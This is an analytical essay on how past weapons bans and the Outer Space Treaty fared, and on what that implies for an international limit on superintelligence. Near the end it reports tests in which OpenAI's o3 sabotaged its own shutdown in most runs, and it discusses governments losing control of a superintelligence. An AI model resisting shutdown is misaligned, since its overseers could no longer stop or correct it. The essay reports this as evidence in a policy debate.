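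The same conference banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, before anyone had developed them. In April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine. When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that the ban covered only projectiles. Germany had already fired shells filled with chemical irritants, to little effect, and both sides were soon using gas shells openly. By the end of the war, armies had fired 66 million of them.

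A new ban on chemical warfare followed in 1925. All the major powers held large stocks of gas in the Second World War, but they hardly used it on the battlefield, and Germany never used it against an enemy that could retaliate with gas. Scharre and Lamberth think the main difference from the First World War was what governments knew. In 1915 they hoped that gas might break the stalemate, but by 1939 they expected it to bring retaliation without changing the outcome. A ban can therefore become easier to keep once the technology arrives, if the weapon proves less useful than governments had hoped.

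### Bombing from the air

The 1899 conference also banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years, because delegates expected more accurate airships to appear soon. Britain did not join. When governments met again in 1907, the ban had expired and the aeroplane had been invented. France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed a renewal. Britain now supported one, because it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. Scharre and Lamberth describe the ban as renewed in 1907, but too few of the leading military powers ratified the new version for it to matter.

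The conference also adopted a rule against bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means", a phrase meant to include attacks from the air. An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in 1911, during a war in Libya. A month after the First World War began, a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians. Lawyers drafted detailed rules on air warfare in 1923, but governments never adopted them. In the early 1930s a disarmament conference considered abolishing bombers but failed to agree, partly because countries could have converted civilian aircraft into bombers. In the Second World War, bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. States did not adopt a formal treaty on air attacks against targets on land until 1977.

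On a more hopeful reading of this history, a failed rule can still give later negotiators wording and arguments to build on, and once states have accepted that a weapon needs limits, they seldom drop the idea entirely. The history of bombing offers some evidence. When French aircraft attacked German factories in 1915, France felt obliged to explain that the factories were making poison gas. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, cited the unadopted rules of 1923 when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China. In 1963 a Tokyo court treated those rules as customary law in a case about the atomic bombs. The historian Tami Davis Biddle has compared the early rules to a "moral trellis" that even the war could not entirely tear down.

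This evidence shows that the early rules affected how governments talked, but it is harder to find a raid that they prevented. Germany held back from bombing British cities at the start of the Second World War, but Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to fear of retaliation. The 1977 treaty might have come about even without the 1899 and 1907 rules, because the destruction of cities gave governments a strong reason to act, and the principle of sparing civilians is much older than aircraft.

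The later rules were also much narrower. The 1899 declaration banned bombing from the air, while the 1977 treaty allows it but restricts the targets. If that counts as the early ban eventually succeeding, so would almost any later rule on the same subject.

The claim is stronger for bullets, where people who wanted the second ban argued directly from the first. It also fits the Outer Space Treaty, whose ban on orbital bombs repeats much of the wording of a 1963 UN resolution. In both cases, states adopted the later rule while it still required them to give up fairly little. Early wording probably helps negotiators who are already close to agreeing, but the history of bombing gives little reason to think it can overcome strong military demand.

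### Blinding lasers

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring it unlawful to blind soldiers with lasers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, supported them and organised meetings of experts. Most governments either knew nothing about such weapons or regarded them as science fiction. Campaigners had no victims to point to, so they compared lasers with the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War.

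Attitudes changed in early 1995, when manufacturers advertised two laser weapons that could blind people. According to Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for a ban, blinding lasers were by then close to full-scale production and deployment. The US Department of Defense reversed its position and cancelled its own research programme. States adopted a protocol banning the weapons on 13 October 1995, and 110 had joined it by July 2024, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

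In 1980 the technology scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma for all early regulation. While a technology is new, people can still control it but cannot foresee its harms, and by the time the harms are obvious, so many people depend on it that it is hard to control. In 1995 blinding lasers were close enough to worry governments, but no army relied on them. An essay published by the ICRC (2019) uses the case to argue that early bans are most likely when a weapon looks imminent.

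The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently appears to have held, but armies have had little temptation to break it. It permits "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily, as well as lasers for measuring distance and guiding weapons. Armies also have plenty of other ways to injure people.

### What lasting bans have in common

Scharre and Lamberth build on two legal scholars' lists of factors that make weapons easy or hard to limit. Sean Watts lists six in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons*, including how new a weapon is, how widely armies have deployed it and whether military hospitals can treat its wounds. Rebecca Crootof lists eight that affect outright bans, including whether the weapon is the only way to achieve some military goal and which countries sign. Both scholars treat effectiveness as probably the most important factor.

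Scharre and Lamberth group their criteria by whether they affect states' desire for a limit or its chances of working. States' desire for a limit depends on a weapon's military value compared with its perceived horror, which can include the danger of starting an arms race or a war as well as the injuries it causes. A limit is more likely to work if it draws a clear line between what it allows and forbids, if armies can realistically comply and check on one another, and if few countries have to agree.

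Five early bans compare roughly as follows:

| Weapon | Military value | Perceived horror | Clear line | States whose consent mattered most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets that explode in the body | Low | High | Yes in purpose, no in weight | European powers | Armies rarely use them |
| Poison gas | Uncertain in 1915, low by 1939 | High | No in 1899, yes in 1925 | European powers at first | Failed in the First World War, mostly held in the Second |
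| Bombs from aircraft | High | High | Yes in 1899, no in 1907 | A few powers with aircraft | Failed |
| Blinding lasers | Low | High | Yes | States able to make them | Apparently held |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Low in 1967, possibly higher now | High | Yes, except for missiles that leave orbit early | Two at first, several now | No known deployment |

Military value explains most of the results. Horror does not, because it was high in every case. A simple ban can also be easier to keep than a rule about when a weapon may be used. The restriction on bombing, for example, protected only undefended towns, which left commanders to decide in wartime what counted as defended.

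Legal form seems to matter much less. Scharre and Lamberth find that it has "little to no bearing" on success, since states have broken binding treaties and kept informal agreements. In their view, states usually comply because they fear an enemy will respond in kind. Their conclusion is a historical judgement, not a statistical result, and the effect of legal form is hard to isolate because states choose it for reasons that also affect compliance.

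These criteria are easier to apply after a weapon arrives. Even then, if armies avoid the weapon, an observer may conclude that it was not very useful, when the ban may be part of the reason. Governments often misjudge a weapon before it arrives, as they did with gas in 1915. Scharre and Lamberth therefore recommend that bans on new weapons describe what the weapon is intended to do. The laser protocol does this, whereas the 400-gram limit on bullets was based on the ammunition of 1868.

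### Wording that survives new inventions

Dum-dum bullets and chlorine canisters both fell outside rules that described the forbidden weapon too narrowly. In *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil (2026) examines which wording avoids this problem. He distinguishes general words, which name a broad category, from vague words, which leave the edges of a category unclear. His main example is a rule about what may enter a park. A rule written in 1885 against horse-drawn carriages would not have covered the first cars a year later, but a rule against vehicles would have, because a car is plainly a vehicle. A rule against large vehicles would be vague, because people could disagree about what counts as large.

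He expects vague rules to let each government choose the reading it prefers, whereas general rules should lead most readers to the same conclusion, even about an invention nobody foresaw.

Canfil tested this on 450 law students and lawyers recruited through American law schools, who competed for about $25,000 in prizes by writing legal advice. They read an imaginary treaty, set in 2039, that allows each country 1,000 "restricted" satellites. A country that had reached its limit wanted to launch a new kind of satellite, and each participant had to say whether it counted as restricted. Canfil randomly varied three things:

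- **The satellite.** It differed from older satellites only slightly, or it followed an unusual path that never exactly repeats.
- **The treaty's wording.** For example, one version defined an orbit by a "planetary barycenter" (a planet's centre of mass) and the other by a "gravitational centerpoint".
- **The client.** Participants advised either a neutral registration office or the government that wanted to launch.

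Under the specific wording, participants generally restricted the familiar satellite but allowed the unusual one, an effect of almost five points on a seven-point scale. Under the looser wording, they tended to restrict both. Which client they advised made no significant difference to their conclusions, but those advising the government relied more on arguments about its credibility, warning that other countries would not accept a convenient reading.

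The experiment did not test vague wording by itself, because the looser treaty contained both general and vague terms. It also measured lawyers' advice, which a government at war or with a large lead to protect may ignore.

Canfil's historical cases provide partial evidence of what happens to early bans when the technology arrives. The 1925 ban on chemical warfare has fewer than 350 words and covers "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and anything analogous. When the United States, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it, used powerful new tear gases in Vietnam in 1965, other governments objected that the ban covered them. A government review in 1969 found that most opinion was against the American view that it did not, and that only Australia and Portugal would openly support that view. In 1975 President Gerald Ford renounced the first use of tear gas in war, except for some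 defensive purposes such as rescues, and the United States ratified the treaty. It gave up a weapon that its army valued, although by then it had left the war.

Canfil contrasts this with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has more than 200 pages and lists individual chemicals. The lists did not include novichok, a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. After a novichok attack in England in 2018, the parties took about two years to add such agents. The omission weakened monitoring, because the lists mainly determine what states must declare and open to inspection. But the convention already covered novichok, because it also defines chemical weapons generally, as toxic chemicals intended for anything other than permitted purposes. Canfil therefore goes too far in concluding that the parties could not accuse Russia of a breach until they updated the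 lists, though the reach of the general definition supports Canfil's broader point about wording.

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty combines both approaches. Its phrase "any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" would probably cover a kind that nobody had imagined in 1967. But it bans only putting such weapons in space, not building them or keeping them on the ground, and it doesn't cover conventional weapons in orbit.

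### Space weapons outside the ban

Most space weapons that states have tested since 1967 fall into those gaps. From 1964 into the 1970s, the United States kept nuclear-armed missiles on a Pacific island, ready to destroy satellites. The treaty did not ban them because they would have flown straight at their targets without entering orbit. In the mid-1970s, the Soviet space station Salyut 3 test-fired a cannon in orbit, which was legal because a cannon is not a weapon of mass destruction. *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) calls the cannon the only weapon for attacking other spacecraft known to have been deployed in orbit.

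The superpowers never agreed on a treaty against anti-satellite weapons, but for a time they held back from testing them. The Soviet Union stopped its tests after 1982, and in 1985 Congress prohibited American tests against objects in space, a few months after a missile fired from a fighter aircraft had destroyed an old American satellite. Scharre and Lamberth count this as unspoken restraint between two states. It did not bind newcomers, and in 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites, creating more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. The United States shot down a failing satellite in 2008, India tested a weapon in 2019, and a Russian test in 2021 forced the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter.

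These tests arguably breached the duties of due regard and consultation in Article IX of the treaty. But the article is vague, in Canfil's terms, because it does not say how much debris is too much. No government has used it to obtain a ruling against another.

The United States on one side, and China and Russia on the other, have proposed limits on space weapons that would mainly constrain their rivals. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the Earth. That December the UN General Assembly called on all states to do the same, by 155 votes to 9, with China and Russia against. The United States gave up little, because it had already shown that it could hit a satellite and the promise limits testing but not possession. China and Russia have instead proposed a treaty against placing any weapons in space, which the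 United States opposes partly because it would not cover missiles on the ground.

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, included plans for weapons in orbit that would destroy missiles in flight. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty allowed such weapons as long as they were not nuclear. One proposal, a laser powered by a nuclear explosion, would have broken the treaty if the United States had stationed it in orbit, so its supporters also considered launching it from submarines when an attack began.

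The main legal obstacle to missile defences in space was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which banned them. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty that allowed tests of defences using new technologies. Senators objected that this was not the treaty they had approved, and the government kept its tests within the traditional reading. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome, with planned interceptors in orbit. No arms control agreement now forbids such interceptors.

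| What a government does | Example | What other governments can do |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the rule | Germany fires gas shells in the First World War | Accuse it of a breach and respond in kind |
| Withdraws | The United States leaves the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Criticise the decision or stop complying themselves |
| Reinterprets the text | The United States accepts that Soviet missiles in a partial orbit do not break Article IV | Object, or let the new reading become normal |
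| Does something the text never covered | China, India, Russia and the United States destroy satellites with non-nuclear missiles | Negotiate a new rule |

No party has withdrawn from the Outer Space Treaty, and no government has proved that another placed a nuclear weapon in orbit. The treaty has lost influence mainly because states have developed weapons it does not cover. PBS News' *Some nations have deployed space weapons. Here's what issues are worrying experts* (2026) reports that specialists want the treaty updated for that reason.

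### A nuclear weapon aimed at satellites

In February 2024 American officials disclosed that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Such a weapon would directly test Article IV, because one explosion in orbit could do far more damage now than in 1967. More than 13,000 satellites operate in low Earth orbit (Cole 2026, *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*). Russia depends less on satellites than the United States does, so it might hope to lose less from such an attack, although the radiation would also damage Russian and Chinese spacecraft.

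In April 2024, the United States and Japan proposed a UN Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the duty not to put nuclear weapons in orbit and urged states not to develop weapons for that purpose. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia said the text ignored other kinds of weapons in space. An amendment supported by Russia and China to keep all weapons out of space had already failed, with seven votes for and seven against.

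Russia did not reject Article IV, and it remained bound by the treaty after the veto. The draft would have gone beyond Article IV by discouraging development, so a government could oppose it without contradicting its legal obligations. But Russia did not object that the draft went too far, and a state that only wanted to reassure others would have had little to lose by voting for it.

German media renewed the allegation in November 2026, reporting that Western intelligence services agree that Russia may put a nuclear-armed satellite into space before the end of the year (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space*, 2026). Russia reportedly assembled the satellite, Sputnik-S, several years ago and keeps it near Moscow (Cotterell, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?*, 2026). The Russian embassy in Berlin called the reports propaganda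 and said that Russia strictly adheres to the Outer Space Treaty. Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, told Cole that he did not think there was evidence that Russia was putting anything nuclear in orbit.

If the reports are true, Russia has not yet broken Article IV, because the satellite is still on the ground. As Cotterell points out, placing the weapon in orbit would be a breach even if it never exploded. Unlike the Soviet missiles of the 1960s, it would remain in orbit with a warhead on board, so even a generous reading of the article would not permit it. Russia could withdraw from the treaty first, but it would have to give a year's notice, which would reveal its plan.

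It would be simpler for Russia to launch the satellite and deny that it was armed. Other governments would then have to prove what was inside, which American officials doubted in 1967 that they could do. Russia's denials suggest that it sees some disadvantage in openly breaking the rule, but they don't show that this would be enough to stop a secret deployment.

### Proposals to repair the treaty

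The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan argue that the institutions created to govern space during the Cold War no longer work as intended. The Outer Space Treaty relies on goodwill, has no real means of enforcement and cannot settle disputes between its parties. They compare it to the League of Nations, which failed to prevent the Second World War. Even so, they call the treaty "our best option to date". They want governments to recognise in law that space is an environment with value of its own, and to consider environmental harm before they license a launch.

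This could help with debris and crowded orbits, where most operators want to keep space usable. It would do less about weapons. Barentine and Venkatesan blame a failure of trust more than gaps in the treaty's text, but the treaty permits anti-satellite missiles and orbital interceptors, so these are a problem even among governments that comply with it.

In *Governing Outer Space*, a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, Sandler (2025) proposes a conference of the parties, a regular meeting where a treaty's members discuss how to apply it. Many environmental treaties have one, but the Outer Space Treaty does not. Sandler suggests this is partly because negotiators developed the model in the early 1970s, a few years after the treaty was signed.

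The conference could clarify the treaty without amending it. A later agreement between the parties about what a treaty means counts in interpreting it, as does their later practice. In 2025 the International Court of Justice indicated that decisions by the UN climate conference can be such agreements. COPUOS already discusses many of the same subjects, but it can only make recommendations, and its membership differs from the treaty's.

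Sandler would begin with subjects on which governments broadly agree:

- how to dispose of old satellites and avoid collisions;
- how closely a state must supervise its companies;
- when a state is liable for damage;
- what it must report about its activities.

Harder questions would come later, such as how the ban on appropriation applies to mining, what counts as a weapon of mass destruction and what it means to place one in orbit. An answer to the last question would have been useful in 1967, when American officials decided by themselves how to treat the Soviet missiles.

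Sandler argues that the conference's decisions would in effect create binding law, but his draft article bars the conference from adding to the parties' rights and obligations. The conference could clarify the word "orbit", but it could not extend the ban to conventional weapons, which account for most of the new military activity.

The conference would also be difficult to set up. The most straightforward way is to amend the treaty, but Sandler considers amendment a politically unrealistic way to change its main rules. A majority of the 118 parties (at least 60) would have to accept the amendment, and it would bind only those that did. The United States would probably need the Senate's consent. The parties could avoid an amendment by agreeing to treat decisions of COPUOS as interpretations of the treaty, but they have had that option for decades without using it.

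The conference would work by consensus, so any party, including states with no space programme, could block a decision. Sandler acknowledges this and points to the climate talks, where a few governments have repeatedly weakened or stopped agreements. On Article IV, Russia could veto any definition that affected its satellite, and the United States could veto any that affected its interceptors.

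## How far advanced AI meets the conditions

The space and weapons cases suggest that states accept an early limit most readily when they give up little by doing so, when nobody is sure of leading, and when others can tell forbidden activity from permitted activity. It also helps if there are no gains to quarrel over, few actors have to agree, and nobody depends on the technology yet. AI in general is already widely used and meets almost none of these conditions. A limit on artificial superintelligence, which does not yet exist, would be an anticipatory agreement and would meet some of them.

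| Condition | Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | AI in general | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of restraint | Low, because missiles did the same job | Very high | Unknown, possibly very high |
| Uncertainty about who will lead | Mattered little | The United States leads by months | High, because nobody knows what a short lead is worth |
| Telling forbidden from permitted | Hard for one armed satellite, easier for a large force | Very hard | Hard, although large data centres are visible |
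| Dividing the gains | Nothing to divide | Already in dispute | No terms agreed |
| Who must agree | Two states | Many states and companies | Two states at first, and the companies they host |
| Maturity | Never deployed | In daily use | Not yet built, but likely to grow out of AI in use |

### The cost of restraint

In 1967, witnesses told the US Senate that the Outer Space Treaty would not stop anything the armed forces had planned. A broad limit on AI, by contrast, would stop a great deal of activity already under way. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that users of one platform, OpenRouter, ran about 85 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) through a single Chinese model in 30 days.

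The money at stake depends mostly on future models. The Chinese developer Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, yet investors valued it at about $65 billion in July 2026, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That is more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. A limit that let companies sell today's models but not build better ones would probably still destroy much of the companies' value.

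A ban on superintelligence alone might require countries to give up less than a broader ban would, because companies could keep improving AI up to some point. The superpowers gave up orbital bombs easily because their missiles could do the same job. Existing AI may be a good substitute for superintelligence in some work, but it couldn't do work that requires a superhuman system, and nobody knows how much that work would be worth. How much countries give up also depends on where negotiators draw the line. If the next commercial model and superintelligence come from the same kind of training, a ban with a safety margin would block some commercial models too.

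### A lead of months

Public measures agree that American models are ahead of Chinese ones but not on how far. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download. The best open-weight model is currently Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index. CAISI (2026) tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on its own benchmarks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK AI Security Institute's results on hacking skills, and China Daily gives an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence.

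| Measure | Period | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public American model | 93 days (scores of 337 and 368) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI's benchmarks (CAISI) | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
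| UK tests of hacking skills (Clark) | Mid-2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and leading closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence's comparison (China Daily) | After September 2026 | Top Chinese and American models | About 3 per cent in performance |

These figures change quickly. Raschka's gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted that on another index from the same testing firm, Kimi scored 55 in October against 58 for the best American model. By 4 December, Kimi trailed by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Some of that change may come from revisions to the index.

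The gap also depends on the task. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. All these comparisons cover models that companies have released or are about to release, and a laboratory may have a stronger model in private.

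The difference in chips is much larger. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply data quickly enough that they don't sit idle. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China's Huawei in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same two years, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying these ratios gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

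That compares two companies' production, not the chips each country has, and American policy could change how many China has. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

Chinese developers may have stayed so close with so few chips partly by copying American models. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect these models' outputs and reproduce their abilities. A follower that learns this way can stay close to the leader without being able to overtake it. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the gap could reach nine months amid export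 controls and a crackdown on such copying. In *As the world debates the risks of AI*, Chan and Castillo (2026) quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calling the gap "narrow and fragile".

The United States therefore has some reason to think it will stay ahead. In the earlier worked example with a large prize, a state rejected a ban if it put its own chance of leading above 0.30, and American officials who look at the chip figures would probably put theirs much higher. They cannot know how much a lead of a few months would matter. It could be decisive if the first superintelligence quickly improved itself, but otherwise the rival would have its own within the year.

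### What inspectors could see

Vaynman and Volpe expected military AI to be among the hardest technologies to monitor. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take the argument further in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They point out that the same model can draft a legal brief, a phishing campaign and part of a protein design in one day, without changing anything an inspector could count.

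They also expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts would make American companies obey it. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record on arms control. In their view, China wants limits partly because it is behind and would gain from slowing the leader. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips, the tools to make them and cloud access to them, while developing its own AI as fast as possible.

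Their argument is strong against rules on how people use AI. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, anyone can strip the safeguards from a capable open-weight model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Governments can't easily control how people use the model after that.

The difficulty of verification is a weaker objection to a limit on building the most powerful models, because building them takes large data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, a model of cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate, without a site visit, that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and uses 170 megawatts. Satellite images alone would not show whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers. Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons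 for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Mauricio Baker, argues that inspectors could reduce the verification problem to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before, if they concentrated on chips and developed the methods early enough.

Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also requires monitoring. The United States can deny China chips only if it knows where chips go, and they describe how badly this works now. For example, Singapore has charged three men over servers with restricted chips, and Chinese organisations have sought access to such chips through cloud services. Better tracking would help both to enforce export controls and to verify a limit on computing power. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the "half-life" of American control over the supply chain is five to ten years. If that is right, the United States has a reason to bargain before its leverage fades.

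This reply does not fully answer them, because export controls can leak and still slow a rival, whereas a ban on superintelligence might fail if a single project escaped notice. American officials accepted in 1966 that they might miss one bomb in orbit because one bomb would not upset the balance, but one hidden superintelligence might. Whether a ban could work therefore depends largely on how much computing power a superintelligence would take to build. If it needed an enormous data centre, hiding the project would be about as hard as hiding a whole force of orbital bombs, but satellites and customs records would be of little use if developers learned to build it with a modest number of chips.

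### Sharing the gains

The Moon Agreement failed partly because it promised to share profits on terms that nobody had settled. A ban on superintelligence would avoid that problem as long as nobody built it, since there would be no profits to share. Governments would face the problem again if they allowed a joint project or let some countries go ahead under licence.

Hatz describes two proposals of this kind. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would have the leading states regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely and withhold chips from countries that stay out. Emery-Xu and colleagues would adapt the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to let a limited number of states have advanced AI and give the others some of the benefits. Critics object that either arrangement would divide the world into members and outsiders, as the nuclear treaty did. Boudreaux and colleagues argue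 that a rival will consider a plan unfair if it preserves one country's lead, as the Soviet Union believed the Baruch Plan did.

Sharing the technology can also spread the danger. Dodge and Hochberg cite Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 programme to share civilian nuclear technology, some of which helped countries build weapons. A government could try to avoid this by giving other countries access to a model over the internet without handing over the model itself. However, Chinese customers have reportedly used such access to American models to train their own.

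Chinese companies already give away some of the gains from AI by letting anyone download their models. The House Homeland Security Committee sees this as a deliberate attempt to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. If free models provoke that reaction, a treaty clause on sharing benefits would probably be hard to write.

### Companies as well as states

Private companies now build the leading AI models and decide when to release them. They had almost no comparable role in space in 1967, when governments paid for the rockets and decided what to launch. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading companies in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China.

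The two governments could still agree between themselves and take responsibility for what their companies do, as Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires in space. But each government would be supervising companies that understand the technology better than it does and that could lose a great deal of money. American mining firms helped turn opinion against the Moon Agreement when lunar mining was still decades away, and AI companies have far more at stake than those firms did.

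In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), Shaw, Herzog and Potter, who work on nuclear non-proliferation at the James Martin Center, want to involve AI companies before their most dangerous capabilities spread. They argue that arms control treaties suit things that states can define, count and inspect, but that AI's main effects will come through the other systems it changes. They also doubt that existing institutions can respond in time, because negotiators removed all mention of AI from the draft outcome of the 2026 nuclear non-proliferation review, and the review still failed.

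In April 2026 the center brought more than 100 people from AI companies, governments and universities to a meeting near Asilomar, where biologists had discussed the risks of combining DNA from different organisms in 1975. The organisers then published seven principles, including keeping decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control and requiring AI developers to help anticipate risks. A second conference is due in April 2027. The project deals with nuclear and biological dangers, so it is not meant to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence.

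An episode from 2026 shows the value of this approach and its main weakness. In April Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The company withheld it from general release and gave selected defenders access. In September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI developer reported that a new open-weight model from Z.ai could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. One company's restraint therefore gave defenders about five months to fix some flaws before others could download a similar model, but it could not keep the capability from spreading.

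A forum can help companies recognise a danger together, but it cannot stop a company that sees an advantage in releasing its model. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that many firms do not yet regard nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility. The biologists of 1975 were easier to hold to their promises because many relied on public grants, to which the American government could attach safety rules. Leading AI companies depend more on investors and customers, who often reward speed. Voluntary restraint is therefore likely to last longer if governments require competitors to show the same restraint, so an agreement between states is still needed.

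### Whether it is still early enough

In *Lessons from history* (2020), Verity Harding, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, takes encouragement from the Outer Space Treaty. She notes that governments concluded it in the middle of the Cold War, when the world was at least as dangerous as today. She sees its limited scope as a strength, because the negotiators settled what they could and left the rest, so basic rules were in place by the time people landed on the Moon. She also stresses political leadership, including Kennedy's commitment to the Moon landing.

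The Outer Space Treaty shows that bitter rivals can agree, but Article IV required them to give up very little. Limits on AI would require countries to give up much more. In a Quartz article about Harding's proposal, Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation says that businesses already use algorithms everywhere, whereas rockets were rare in the 1960s. He also thinks any treaty would need a body able to update its rules, which the Outer Space Treaty lacks.

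Harding accepts that the treaty's negotiators did not foresee today's private space companies. She overstates slightly when she writes that the treaty does not account for them, because Article VI applies to them. But the treaty does leave open what they may own and sell.

Her argument for a narrow agreement works better for superintelligence than for AI in general, because governments could ban one thing that nobody has and leave existing products alone. But it is hard to know when a developer is about to build it. A satellite is either in orbit or not, while a company may discover how capable a model is only after training it. A ban would therefore have to apply earlier, to something officials can measure, such as the computing power used in training. Such a limit would restrict technology that companies already use, so it would lose some of the advantage of coming early.

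Waiting for clearer evidence is also risky. Hatz cites research by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe on how a sense of crisis over the atomic bomb made plans like Baruch's respectable between 1944 and 1951. No event has yet produced similar agreement about the dangers of AI. If one did, the technology might already exist by the time governments were ready to accept strict limits, as the bomb did in 1946.

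### When the winner could lose control

The chance that a country would lose control of its own superintelligence makes winning less valuable and so favours a ban, but how much it helps depends on what each government believes. In the earlier example with a large prize, both states could accept a ban only when each expected to lose more than 8 from a shared catastrophe. If each would lose 100 in the catastrophe and they agree on the risk, that risk has to be above 8 per cent. If one state instead puts the risk at 2 per cent and the other at 20 per cent, the less worried state accepts a ban only if its chance of leading is below 35 per cent, and the more worried state accepts only if its own chance is below 80 per cent. A ban is then possible only when the less worried state has between a 20 and a 35 per cent chance of leading, and it will refuse if it is ahead.

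Dodge and Hochberg oppose a treaty, but they provide some evidence for the danger. They cite 2025 tests in which the group Palisade Research tried to shut down OpenAI's o3 model during a task. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an explicit instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that AI is, in layman's terms, developing "a mind of its own", and that controlling its spread matters greatly. Yet they want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible, and keeping chips from China would not protect Americans from losing control of an American system.

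They could answer that a larger lead would give American developers time to be careful. Hatz reports reasons to doubt this. The philosopher Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project and concluded that even very tight security would leave AI rivals close behind, with little time for safety work at the end. In a model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and safety research can sometimes increase total risk by encouraging developers to deploy a system sooner.

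The shutdown tests show that training can produce a system that resists being turned off, but they used contrived situations and a model that is now old. A government cannot use them to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and the case for a ban in the example depends on whether that risk is 2 per cent or 20.

Even a government that took the danger seriously might race to build superintelligence first if it thought a rival would build it anyway, and with less care. The possibility of losing control would make both winning and losing the race less attractive. A ban could resolve this only if each government trusted that the other had stopped, so the danger makes verification more important but no easier. Boudreaux and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from nuclear history. They argue that the superpowers cooperated on non-proliferation only after each had become vulnerable to the other,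 and that an AI agreement is unlikely until major powers see a common interest in restraint.

### The limits of analogy

Critics question whether nuclear weapons and space are useful precedents for AI. Hatz lists their main objections. AI is a general-purpose technology, it consists largely of software, private companies develop it, and governments disagree about its risks. The nuclear age is also a single case, so nobody can tell which of its features caused the outcome or what would have happened otherwise.

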